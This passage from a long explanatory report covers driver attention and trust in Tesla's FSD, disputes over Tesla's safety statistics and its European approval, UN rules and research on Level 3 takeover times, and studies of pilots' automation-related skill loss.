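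At MIT, Morando and co-workers (2021) studied where Autopilot users looked during ordinary motorway driving, analysing 290 occasions on which drivers switched the system off in non-urgent situations. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The longest and most frequent were unrelated to driving and went down or to the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road.

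Simulator research suggests the same, although its drivers used conditional automation (Level 3). In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people who had no other task to do. These drivers kept their attention on the road when driving manually, but spent long periods looking at a tablet with information about the automation while the car drove. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Pipkorn and co-workers, in which drivers looked at the road 41.2% of the time during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. Those drivers had other things to do, so the figures are better evidence of what people do when free to look away than of how FSD owners behave when they obey the rules.

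Trust affects whether people switch the automation on as well as how closely they watch it. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive through a simulated city with roadworks. The participants could turn the automation on or off, and at intervals they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. For each person, the model updates trust every second:

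next trust = a × present trust + b × difficulty + c

Difficulty is 1 at roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The numbers a, b and c differ from person to person, and the closer a is to 1, the more slowly trust changes. Similar equations describe perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that a person will use the automation if trust is high enough, the risk seems low enough or the workload is heavy enough.

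Changes in trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most participants' decisions, and workload mattered for only one participant. A driver who thinks the road is safe may therefore use the automation without trusting it much. If this holds outside the simulator, each improvement to FSD could increase its use by raising trust and by making the trip feel less risky. However, the model fitted only some participants well, and the automation never failed, so the experiment could not show how quickly an error would reduce their reliance.

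Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, told the San Francisco Chronicle that he uses Tesla's system about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot. On one trip, the car stopped for two pedestrians he had not noticed. He took this as proof of how good the system is, and the car may well have prevented a collision. But Hashimi was supposed to be supervising the system, and he would not have caught its mistake if it had failed to detect the pedestrians.

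Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has used FSD for about half of his driving over 16 months and says he always watches the road. He tries to anticipate how he would react and compares that with what the car does. This is close to what good supervision requires, but it sounds like at least as much work as driving, and few people buy the system to do that much work.

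### Is supervised driving safer than manual driving?

Tesla argues that a driver and FSD together crash less often than a driver alone. Its finance chief has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes, which would make it about seven times safer. A safety benefit is plausible because the software never gets tired and watches in every direction, while the human can correct its mistakes. The dispute is over whether Tesla's figures measure this benefit.

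In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised four objections in a letter to NHTSA, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation from 28 May (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

| What Tesla did | How it could flatter FSD |
|---|---|
| Counted its own crashes if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing | Milder crashes are missing from Tesla's total but included in the national one |
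| Compared its cars with the average vehicle on US roads | The average vehicle is older and has fewer safety features |
| Counted a crash only if FSD was on at impact or in the five seconds before | A crash is left out if the driver took over earlier to escape an error |
| Relied on data that cars send automatically | Cars without a signal, or with damaged equipment, may send nothing |

The mismatch behind the first objection could create a large false benefit on its own. If two identical groups of cars each had 100 crashes that required a tow, with airbags deploying in 40 of them, counting airbag crashes in one group and tows in the other would make the first look 60% safer. National figures for airbag crashes were available, so Tesla could have avoided this problem.

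The choice of time window is harder to settle. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This includes more of the crashes in which a driver took over too late or steered the wrong way, but also crashes that the driver caused. In July 2026, for example, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). An override can be a driver's mistake or a failed attempt to correct the car, and telling which requires the details of each crash.

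Those details are often missing from public records. The senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of such crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more deaths in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and they also encountered redacted records. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the agency's data. NHTSA says it collects crash reports as an early warning of defects and did not design the programme to compare companies.

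The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, reports in *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* that Reuters interviewed a former engineer, nine people who had labelled video for Tesla, and eleven outside traffic specialists. Former labellers described seeing cars hit a concrete wall and nearly strike children. Their accounts show that FSD made serious errors, but people who review video of a system's mistakes are poorly placed to judge how rare those mistakes are.

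These objections show that Tesla's ratios of seven and ten are unreliable, but not that supervised FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. A better comparison would use the same car models on the same kinds of road, with and without FSD, and count the same kinds of crash.

### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, came closer to a like-for-like comparison when it approved FSD for the Netherlands in 2026. It compared test cars using FSD in Europe with Tesla's newest models driven without it, so older cars did not skew the results. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it checked Tesla's statistics and ran more than 1,000 tests of its own over 18 months. RDW gave this account in response to questions in the Dutch parliament. According to ETSC, Reuters had reported the day before the minister addressed those questions that Tesla gave European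 regulators misleading safety data.

RDW concluded that strict driver monitoring makes FSD "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", a lower standard than being safer than an attentive person driving by hand. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC argues that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires. Popa (2026) notes in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, so the public cannot check RDW's comparison.

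RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD without any "relevant incidents". This is encouraging but weak evidence about severe crashes. At the Swedish rate that Victor and colleagues cite, one severe or fatal crash per 39.1 million kilometres, ordinary drivers would have a 54% chance of covering the same distance without one. A true rate as high as one per 8 million kilometres, about five times the Swedish rate, would also be statistically compatible with no such crashes over that distance.

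The Dutch total comes to about 600 kilometres per car, so most owners had had little time to become complacent. The San Antonio driver, by contrast, had nearly 12,000 miles on his car when he crashed. RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of the usual once a year, which should help it see whether drivers become less careful.

### The European vote

An EU country can recognise the Dutch approval on its own, and seven had done so by early October 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Finnish regulator Traficom (2026) had expected the vote in October.

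Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister supported approval that month and that Tesla offered to change the system's name. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new name gives buyers a more accurate idea of their job, which could affect safety, as the experiment by Körber and co-workers suggests.

Drivers could set Tesla's system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Sweden indicated in June that it might vote against approval because of how the system handles speed limits. On 3 November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the top speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. An alert driver who took 1.7 seconds to get the brakes working would need about 43 metres to stop from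 that speed, compared with 66 metres before.

Italy's support later in November brought the number of countries in favour to 12 of the required 15, according to Prior (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. The committee had again postponed its meeting. The *Q&A* (2026) published on 1 December by the campaign group ETSC gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

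## Conditional automation: how long drivers need to take back control

In every case so far, somebody had to watch the road constantly. Conditional automation (Level 3) lets the driver read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. Its safety depends on how long drivers take to resume control, and on whether the car can detect early enough that they must.

### From request to automatic stop

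Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the best-known system of this kind, falls under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers cars that control their own steering and speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original limit of 60 km/h in effect confined these systems to traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment raising the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The higher limit applies only to systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop, according to *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues.

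The car must check that the driver stays available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt, the car must request a takeover. It must also have detected at least two kinds of sign that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover. A driver who fell asleep just after showing these signs could sleep for 45 seconds before the request and at least another 10 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time.

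Once the car issues a request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", events follow a set order.

| Seconds after the request begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Its built-in screens stop showing films and other entertainment. The car keeps driving. |
| 4 at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel. |
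| Any time | The driver takes over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating, or by taking hold of the wheel while paying attention to the road. |
| 10 at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car turns on its hazard lights and begins to stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. |
| At a standstill | The system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The driver cannot use the system again until the next time the car is started. |

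The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder, but if it cannot change lanes, it stops in its current one. The driver can still take over while the car slows down. After a takeover, the car must not switch by itself to a lesser form of continuous assistance, such as automatic lane-keeping, so that there is less doubt about who is driving.

### Ten seconds at 60 and 130 km/h

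The same ten seconds cover more than twice the distance at the higher speed limit.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop, braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance from request to standstill | about 200 m | about 525 m |
| Total time from request to standstill | 14 s | 19 s |
| Shortest detection range the regulation allows | 46 m | 150 m |
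| Time to cover that range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

If an event is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before getting there if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, that is at least half a kilometre ahead. The car must issue the request for unexpected events, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a truck, as soon as it detects them.

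The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time a driver has before the car begins to stop, and the road may not be clear for that long. A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects an obstacle at 150 metres, the minimum detection range for that speed, would reach it in about four seconds. Even the alert supervisor in the earlier truck example would need about 155 metres to react and stop from that speed, and someone looking up from a book would need more. The regulation bases the detection range on how quickly the car itself can stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car would need 130 metres, which leaves it about half a second to start braking.

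The car is responsible for avoiding sudden obstacles. When a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary and may also swerve. The takeover request is for situations in which the car can keep driving safely for a while but cannot continue the journey without the driver.

### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first response with the wheel, the brake or a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had been given a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

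The table shows how the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Looking at something else with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
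| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |
| Request with vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

The last two figures each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people in their seventies.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have a longer time budget, partly because they choose to check their mirrors and adjust their position first. A slow average in a test with a long time budget therefore does not prove that drivers could not have acted sooner. Drivers who took over quickly in an emergency may not have been ready.

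Handheld devices cause a more physical delay. According to Zhang and colleagues, moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover may be urgent, and suggest a mounted display could be safer. The UN regulation only partly addresses this problem, because a car can turn off a film on its own screen but not one on the driver's phone.

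Drivers take back control faster with practice, which suggests that the 2.72-second average is too short for a good system. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many had practised by the later trials. As systems improve and issue fewer requests, drivers get less practice. Owners may go months between requests, and would probably respond more like people doing it for the first time.

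Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may respond faster on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, gives an average response time of 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But the drivers and situations also differed from those in the simulator studies, so the difference in response times can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

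### Why a budget for the average driver fails

Takeover times have a long upper tail, with some drivers taking two or three times as long as the average. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the average would leave these drivers too little time.

Their review includes a 2018 experiment by Li and co-workers, in which drivers were reading when they received a request in light traffic. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. To estimate how many would miss a given time budget, suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail on one side. The logarithm of the takeover time then follows an ordinary bell curve, with

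σ² = ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²)

median = mean ÷ √(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²)

For the younger drivers, σ is 0.47 and the median is 3.2 seconds. A time of 10 seconds is (ln 10 − ln 3.2) ÷ 0.47, or about 2.4, standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so about 0.8% of these drivers would take longer. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Time budget (seconds) | Younger drivers not yet in control | Older drivers not yet in control |
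|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 41% | 60% |
| 5 | 18% | 29% |
| 7 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

A time budget equal to the younger group's average would be too short for two in five of them, and the 7 seconds researchers have often used for distracted drivers would be too short for one in twenty. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 2 in 10,000 younger drivers beyond 10 seconds, compared with 80 in 10,000 under the curve used here.

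These percentages could be too high, because the drivers in the experiment faced no urgent hazard and some would have moved faster if they had. They could also be too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies generally leave people who never responded out of the average, and that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep. A curve fitted only to people who were awake can't be used to estimate how common those cases are.

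Under the UN regulation, the car stops automatically if the driver doesn't take back control within ten seconds. This is much better than continuing with nobody driving, but if the car stops in a motorway lane, other drivers may hit it, just as both BlueCruise drivers hit stationary cars.

### How much time to allow

A driver also needs time after taking over to steer round the hazard or slow down. Liang and colleagues call this extra time the takeover buffer:

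time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

They cite a 2021 study by Li and co-workers, which found that drivers needed a buffer of at least four seconds to keep collisions below a chosen rate. A ten-second budget would then leave six seconds for the takeover. On the curves above, 9% of the younger drivers and 16% of the older ones would take longer than that.

Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Across these studies, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, or about 8.7 seconds in total. This is close to the regulation's ten seconds, but it averages recommendations for different speeds and situations. One of the studies found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

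More time does not always help, because drivers may mistake a request for a false alarm if it comes long before any visible problem. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will take to respond in the current situation and adds a suitable buffer. A driver holding a phone in both hands would get an earlier request than one watching the road.

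This would make better use of the available time, but the prediction would have to allow for an unusually slow response as well as the most likely one, or it would leave the same drivers with too little time as a fixed budget does. Much of the evidence about the driver would come from cameras, which work less well in poor light or when something blocks their view, as the Philadelphia crash suggests. The car can choose when to ask the driver to take over only if it identifies the problem well in advance.

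### Sound, vibration and peppermint

Sound and vibration work better than a visual signal alone because they reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. Other changes to the warning have had little effect on how quickly drivers take over. Signals that indicate the direction of a hazard did not shorten the average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, though they might help drivers choose a better response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing drivers and giving them more time, for example with longer-range sensors, would help more than new kinds of takeover request.

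Some researchers split the warning into an early signal that a takeover may be coming and a later instruction to act. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested peppermint scent as the early signal. Their 18 participants spent 20 minutes in a monotonous simulated drive before hearing the takeover request. An experimenter was told to release the scent with the sound in some trials and three seconds before it in others. Participants reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials with the simultaneous release and 2 of 8 with the earlier one.

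Technical problems left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, and the timing of the scent varied along with the driving scenario, so the experiment cannot show which timing works better. A scent also takes time to drift through the cabin, and nobody measured when it reached the driver. Three seconds of extra warning in the software may therefore give the driver much less, or none.

### In control but looking elsewhere

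Drivers can take back control quickly but unsafely. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover time is measured only up to the first movement of the controls, so these responses look good by that measure.

A later thesis, Pipkorn's *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), describes in more detail what drivers did after a request to take back control. It covers four experiments on a test track and public roads, in which researchers imitated automation in real cars. Drivers looked at the instrument panel, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, in an order that varied from person to person. For up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving.

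At 130 km/h, a car travels 540 metres in 15 seconds. Someone who took control after the average 2.72 seconds could drive for another 12 seconds while paying less attention to the road than usual. Under the UN regulation, the handover would be complete as soon as the driver steered with a hand on the wheel. Some of the glances away from the road were probably useful, since drivers have to find the controls and check that the automation is off. But an unexpected hazard during these seconds could catch the driver off guard, even if they appear to have taken over successfully.

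Despite this lapse, every driver in Pipkorn's experiments responded to the takeover requests and coped with the hazards that followed. The thesis also reports the planned repeat of the Volvo obstacle test, in which the automation requested a takeover before the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, whereas 28% of the drivers in the original experiments, who got no warning, had hit the obstacle.

Pipkorn concludes that a clear and early request makes drivers understand that they must act. The Volvo drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to react, but a driver who has returned to manual driving after a request has no reason to wait. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the warning, because the drivers in the repeat were free to look away beforehand, while the original drivers had to supervise the car. It does show that drivers who have not been watching can do better than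 drivers who have, provided that the request comes in time.

### Failures the car does not foresee

This result supports the case for Level 3. If people are poor at watching a reliable machine, it seems better to let them stop watching and alert them when they need to take over. This argument works only for problems the car detects, and the UN regulation sets different rules for different kinds of problems.

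| Problem | What the car must do | What the driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance, such as a motorway exit | Request a takeover early enough to stop first | At least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop |
| Detected on the way, such as roadworks or bad weather | Request a takeover on detection | Usually the same, though the car may have to brake for an obstacle sooner |
| Imminent collision | Brake hard, and swerve if appropriate | No need to act |
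| Severe fault, such as a loss of power or brakes | Try to hand over safely, though it may begin to stop at once | Possibly no time at all |
| Error that the car does not detect | Nothing, because nothing triggers a response | No warning |

The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control. Engineers can test for this, but they cannot guarantee it for errors that nobody has thought of. Under the regulation, a single perception error should also not create a hazard, and manufacturers must explain how their design prevents this. The car's design is therefore the main protection against silent failures.

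Giving up the driver's attention can still be a good bargain. Suppose that drivers mishandle 2% of the failures that the car announces, as in the earlier example, and miss every failure it does not announce. If 26.5% of dangerous failures are silent, the overall chance that the driver fails is

0.265 × 1 + 0.735 × 0.02 = 0.28

This equals the 28% of supervising drivers who crashed on the Volvo track. On these assumptions, the car must give good warning of more than about three-quarters of its dangerous failures for a driver who reads until called to be safer than one who supervises.

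The share of failures that the car does not detect could grow as a system improves, even while the total number of failures falls, because engineers can more easily find the failures that the car announces. The regulation requires cars to record takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops and collisions. An undetected error shows up in these records only if it leads to a recorded event, such as a collision or a driver grabbing the wheel. Otherwise, the manufacturer may never learn of it.

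Some experts think that a Level 3 driver should keep watching the road anyway. In late 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority through real traffic jams. Each sat in the back of a car, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system. The assessors received 88 takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without one. They kept checking the surrounding traffic while the system was driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that safe use requires active monitoring, which would make Level 3 less distinct from Level 2.

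The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system, and had asked them to describe what they saw and thought. Because the assessors judge other drivers for a living, they would probably have stayed attentive anyway. The study shows how careful experts behave when asked to watch, but owners who have paid for a system that allows them to look away are likely to do so.

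### What was on sale in late 2026

In late 2026, private buyers could find hardly any new cars with conditional automation, because the two German carmakers that had led its introduction were scaling it back. Mercedes introduced its system, Drive Pilot, in 2021, according to EVMagz, and brought it to the United States in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. There, it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), WardsAuto reports. Mercedes later raised the system's speed limit on German motorways to 95 km/h, but Carscoops reports that the increase did not apply in the United States.

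The revised S-Class of January 2026 came without Drive Pilot, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it later in the year. Dnistran describes the withdrawal as temporary in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. In February, Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) reported that BMW was also dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series.

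The reasons given were mainly commercial and legal. Mercedes told WardsAuto that state-by-state approval was complex and that it had reassessed the system's value to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. For BMW, Autoblog cites cost, legal issues and low demand. A system that works only in slow motorway traffic gives drivers few chances to look away, yet needs expensive backup equipment. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes's newer assistance system into a Level 3 system would mainly require duplicate steering, braking and power supplies.

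That newer system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is partial automation that can handle busy city streets. Mercedes has replaced a system that let drivers look away in a traffic jam with one that does much more but needs constant supervision. Drivers are again responsible for noticing silent failures, and they have less time to react to them on city streets.

Other companies are still moving toward Level 3. Sina Auto's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026) reports that China has approved two models, which only designated companies may operate. The Deepal SL03 can drive itself at up to 50 km/h on congested roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox Alpha S6 at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. People can ride in them as taxi passengers but cannot buy them. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China published its first mandatory safety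 standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in September 2026.

Volkswagen has a permit to test conditional automation in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to have the technology ready in 2027, but Lambert (2026) stresses that the permit does not allow sales (*Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce conditional automation first in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

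The next systems will also work at higher speeds. Mercedes is developing one that works at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has permission to test at up to 120 km/h. Higher speeds would make the systems useful on far more journeys, but a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in ten seconds, twice as far as one at the original UN limit.

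## Whether unused flying and driving skills fade

A driver who lets the car do most of the driving gets less practice, and may drive worse when the car needs help. If so, drivers would mishandle more failures even if they watched the road closely. Capable automated cars are too new to show the effect over decades, but airline pilots have used reliable automation for that long. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that pilots use it for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

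### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. They flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used, with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

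The researchers tested hand control separately from the mental work of flying. Hand control means reading the instruments and moving the controls to hold a course, height and speed. The mental work includes keeping track of the aircraft's position, knowing what comes next and working out why an instrument looks wrong. In the navigation test, pilots had to use older radio beacons instead of the computer that normally follows the route and shows it on a map. In the fault test, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that pilots normally get about faulty instruments.

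| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control on arrival, with no autopilot or steering guidance | Hold the course | 1 of 48 |
| | Stay within 10 knots of the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| | Stay within 300 feet of the assigned height | 5 of 48 |
| Navigation without the computer | Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| | Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| | Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
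| | Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Diagnosing a faulty instrument | Height | 3 of 16 |
| | Heading | 7 of 16 |
| | Airspeed | 1 of 16 |

The pilots' hand-flying skills had declined slightly. With the autopilot on, they made four speed errors and one altitude error on the same arrival. They did much worse on the mental tasks, and only one pilot completed the navigation test without a mistake. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio equipment, but many failed to check the chart and decide what to do next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then did not descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture, rely on it, and update it.

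In the fault test, the pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, yet many kept following the faulty instrument. Twelve of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When the airspeed reading failed, 15 set off the warning for a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it, these pilots noticed the problem but did not respond correctly.

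The researchers had no earlier results to compare with the pilots' performance. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacon and none still practised it, so the researchers infer that their skills had faded. But the navigation tasks may simply have been harder than the hand-control tasks. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and co-workers, which Casner and colleagues describe, provides better evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch's team trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. Hand control held up well, while memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

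Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. During simulator sessions, they asked 16 pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind-wandering was also measured only during these sessions, so the errors could come from distraction that day rather than skills lost through years of inattention.

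### Recent practice counts for more than experience

Ebbatson's 2009 thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British airline. In a simulator, each pilot approached a runway in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, steering guidance or automatic throttle. They could not see the runway at the lowest permitted height, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. The thesis's findings on recent practice later appeared in a 2010 journal article.

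All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check, yet examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak, and 77% believed that automation had eroded their skills. Their total flying hours did not predict how well they flew. Those who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in airspeed control.

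Ebbatson compared recent practice with 74 measures of performance. If practice had no effect, about four of the comparisons would probably have come out significant by chance. Twelve were significant, and in each, pilots with more practice performed better. Practice may not have caused all of the difference, though, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) avoided part of this problem by comparing pilots whose routes gave them different amounts of practice. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the path to the runway less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience. How often a long-haul pilot lands depends more on the airline than on the pilot, but the two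 groups may still have differed in other ways.

Medicine provides a closer parallel to watching for hazards. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and co-workers. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI to help spot them, and in 22.4% afterward. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

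### What regulators ask of pilots

In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the FAA encouraged airlines to include hand flying in ordinary flights and training. A 2016 audit concluded that the agency lacked "a sufficient process" to assess pilots' manual skills, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2016). Gan and Gan report that the FAA also had limited means of finding out how often pilots flew by hand.

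The FAA's current non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft" and advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on ordinary flights. A binding US rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement without practising the navigation and fault diagnosis tasks that pilots performed worst in Casner's experiment.

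To keep an active licence, operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. They also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies. An ordinary driving licence generally carries no comparable requirement, even for someone who has let the car drive for years.

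### Lost, never learned or briefly unready

A driver who takes over badly may have lost a skill, never learned it, or not been ready because the car was driving a moment earlier. All three can cause the same late braking or clumsy steering, but they need different remedies.

| | Lost skill | Skill never learned | Brief unreadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The driver has stopped practising | The driver began with automation | The driver has not been following the road |
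| How to recognise it | Driving is worse than in the driver's own earlier tests, even after a short spell at the wheel | The driver has never performed well without help | Driving soon returns to normal |
| Likely remedy | Refresher practice | Training without automation | An earlier takeover request |

Most experimental evidence on drivers concerns temporary unreadiness to take over, rather than loss of skill. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, a simulator study, 30 people watched a film while the car drove for ten minutes, then for an hour, then for another ten minutes. They took over less well after the hour. An hour is too short for driving skill to fade, so the result reflects the driver's state at the time, such as drowsiness.

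The effect may be smaller in a real car. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn and co-workers, reports that the 17 drivers in the test-track roadworks experiment described earlier showed only slight increases in speed and acceleration after automated driving.

Much less evidence exists on people who learn to drive with automation. *Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019), from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, notes that most research had assumed experienced drivers and that the question of how automation affects learners remained largely unanswered. Studies of pilots cannot settle that question either. Casner and colleagues warn that their encouraging result for hand control depends on pilots having mastered it first, and may not hold if training changes.

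An experiment with learners suggests that this warning applies to driving. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, had 60 people, mostly students, practise either racing or parallel parking in a simulator. One group practised alone, a second shared the controls with software that supplied 80% of the input, and a third had software that also guided them toward situations where they were likely to learn the most. Everyone drove unaided before and after practising.

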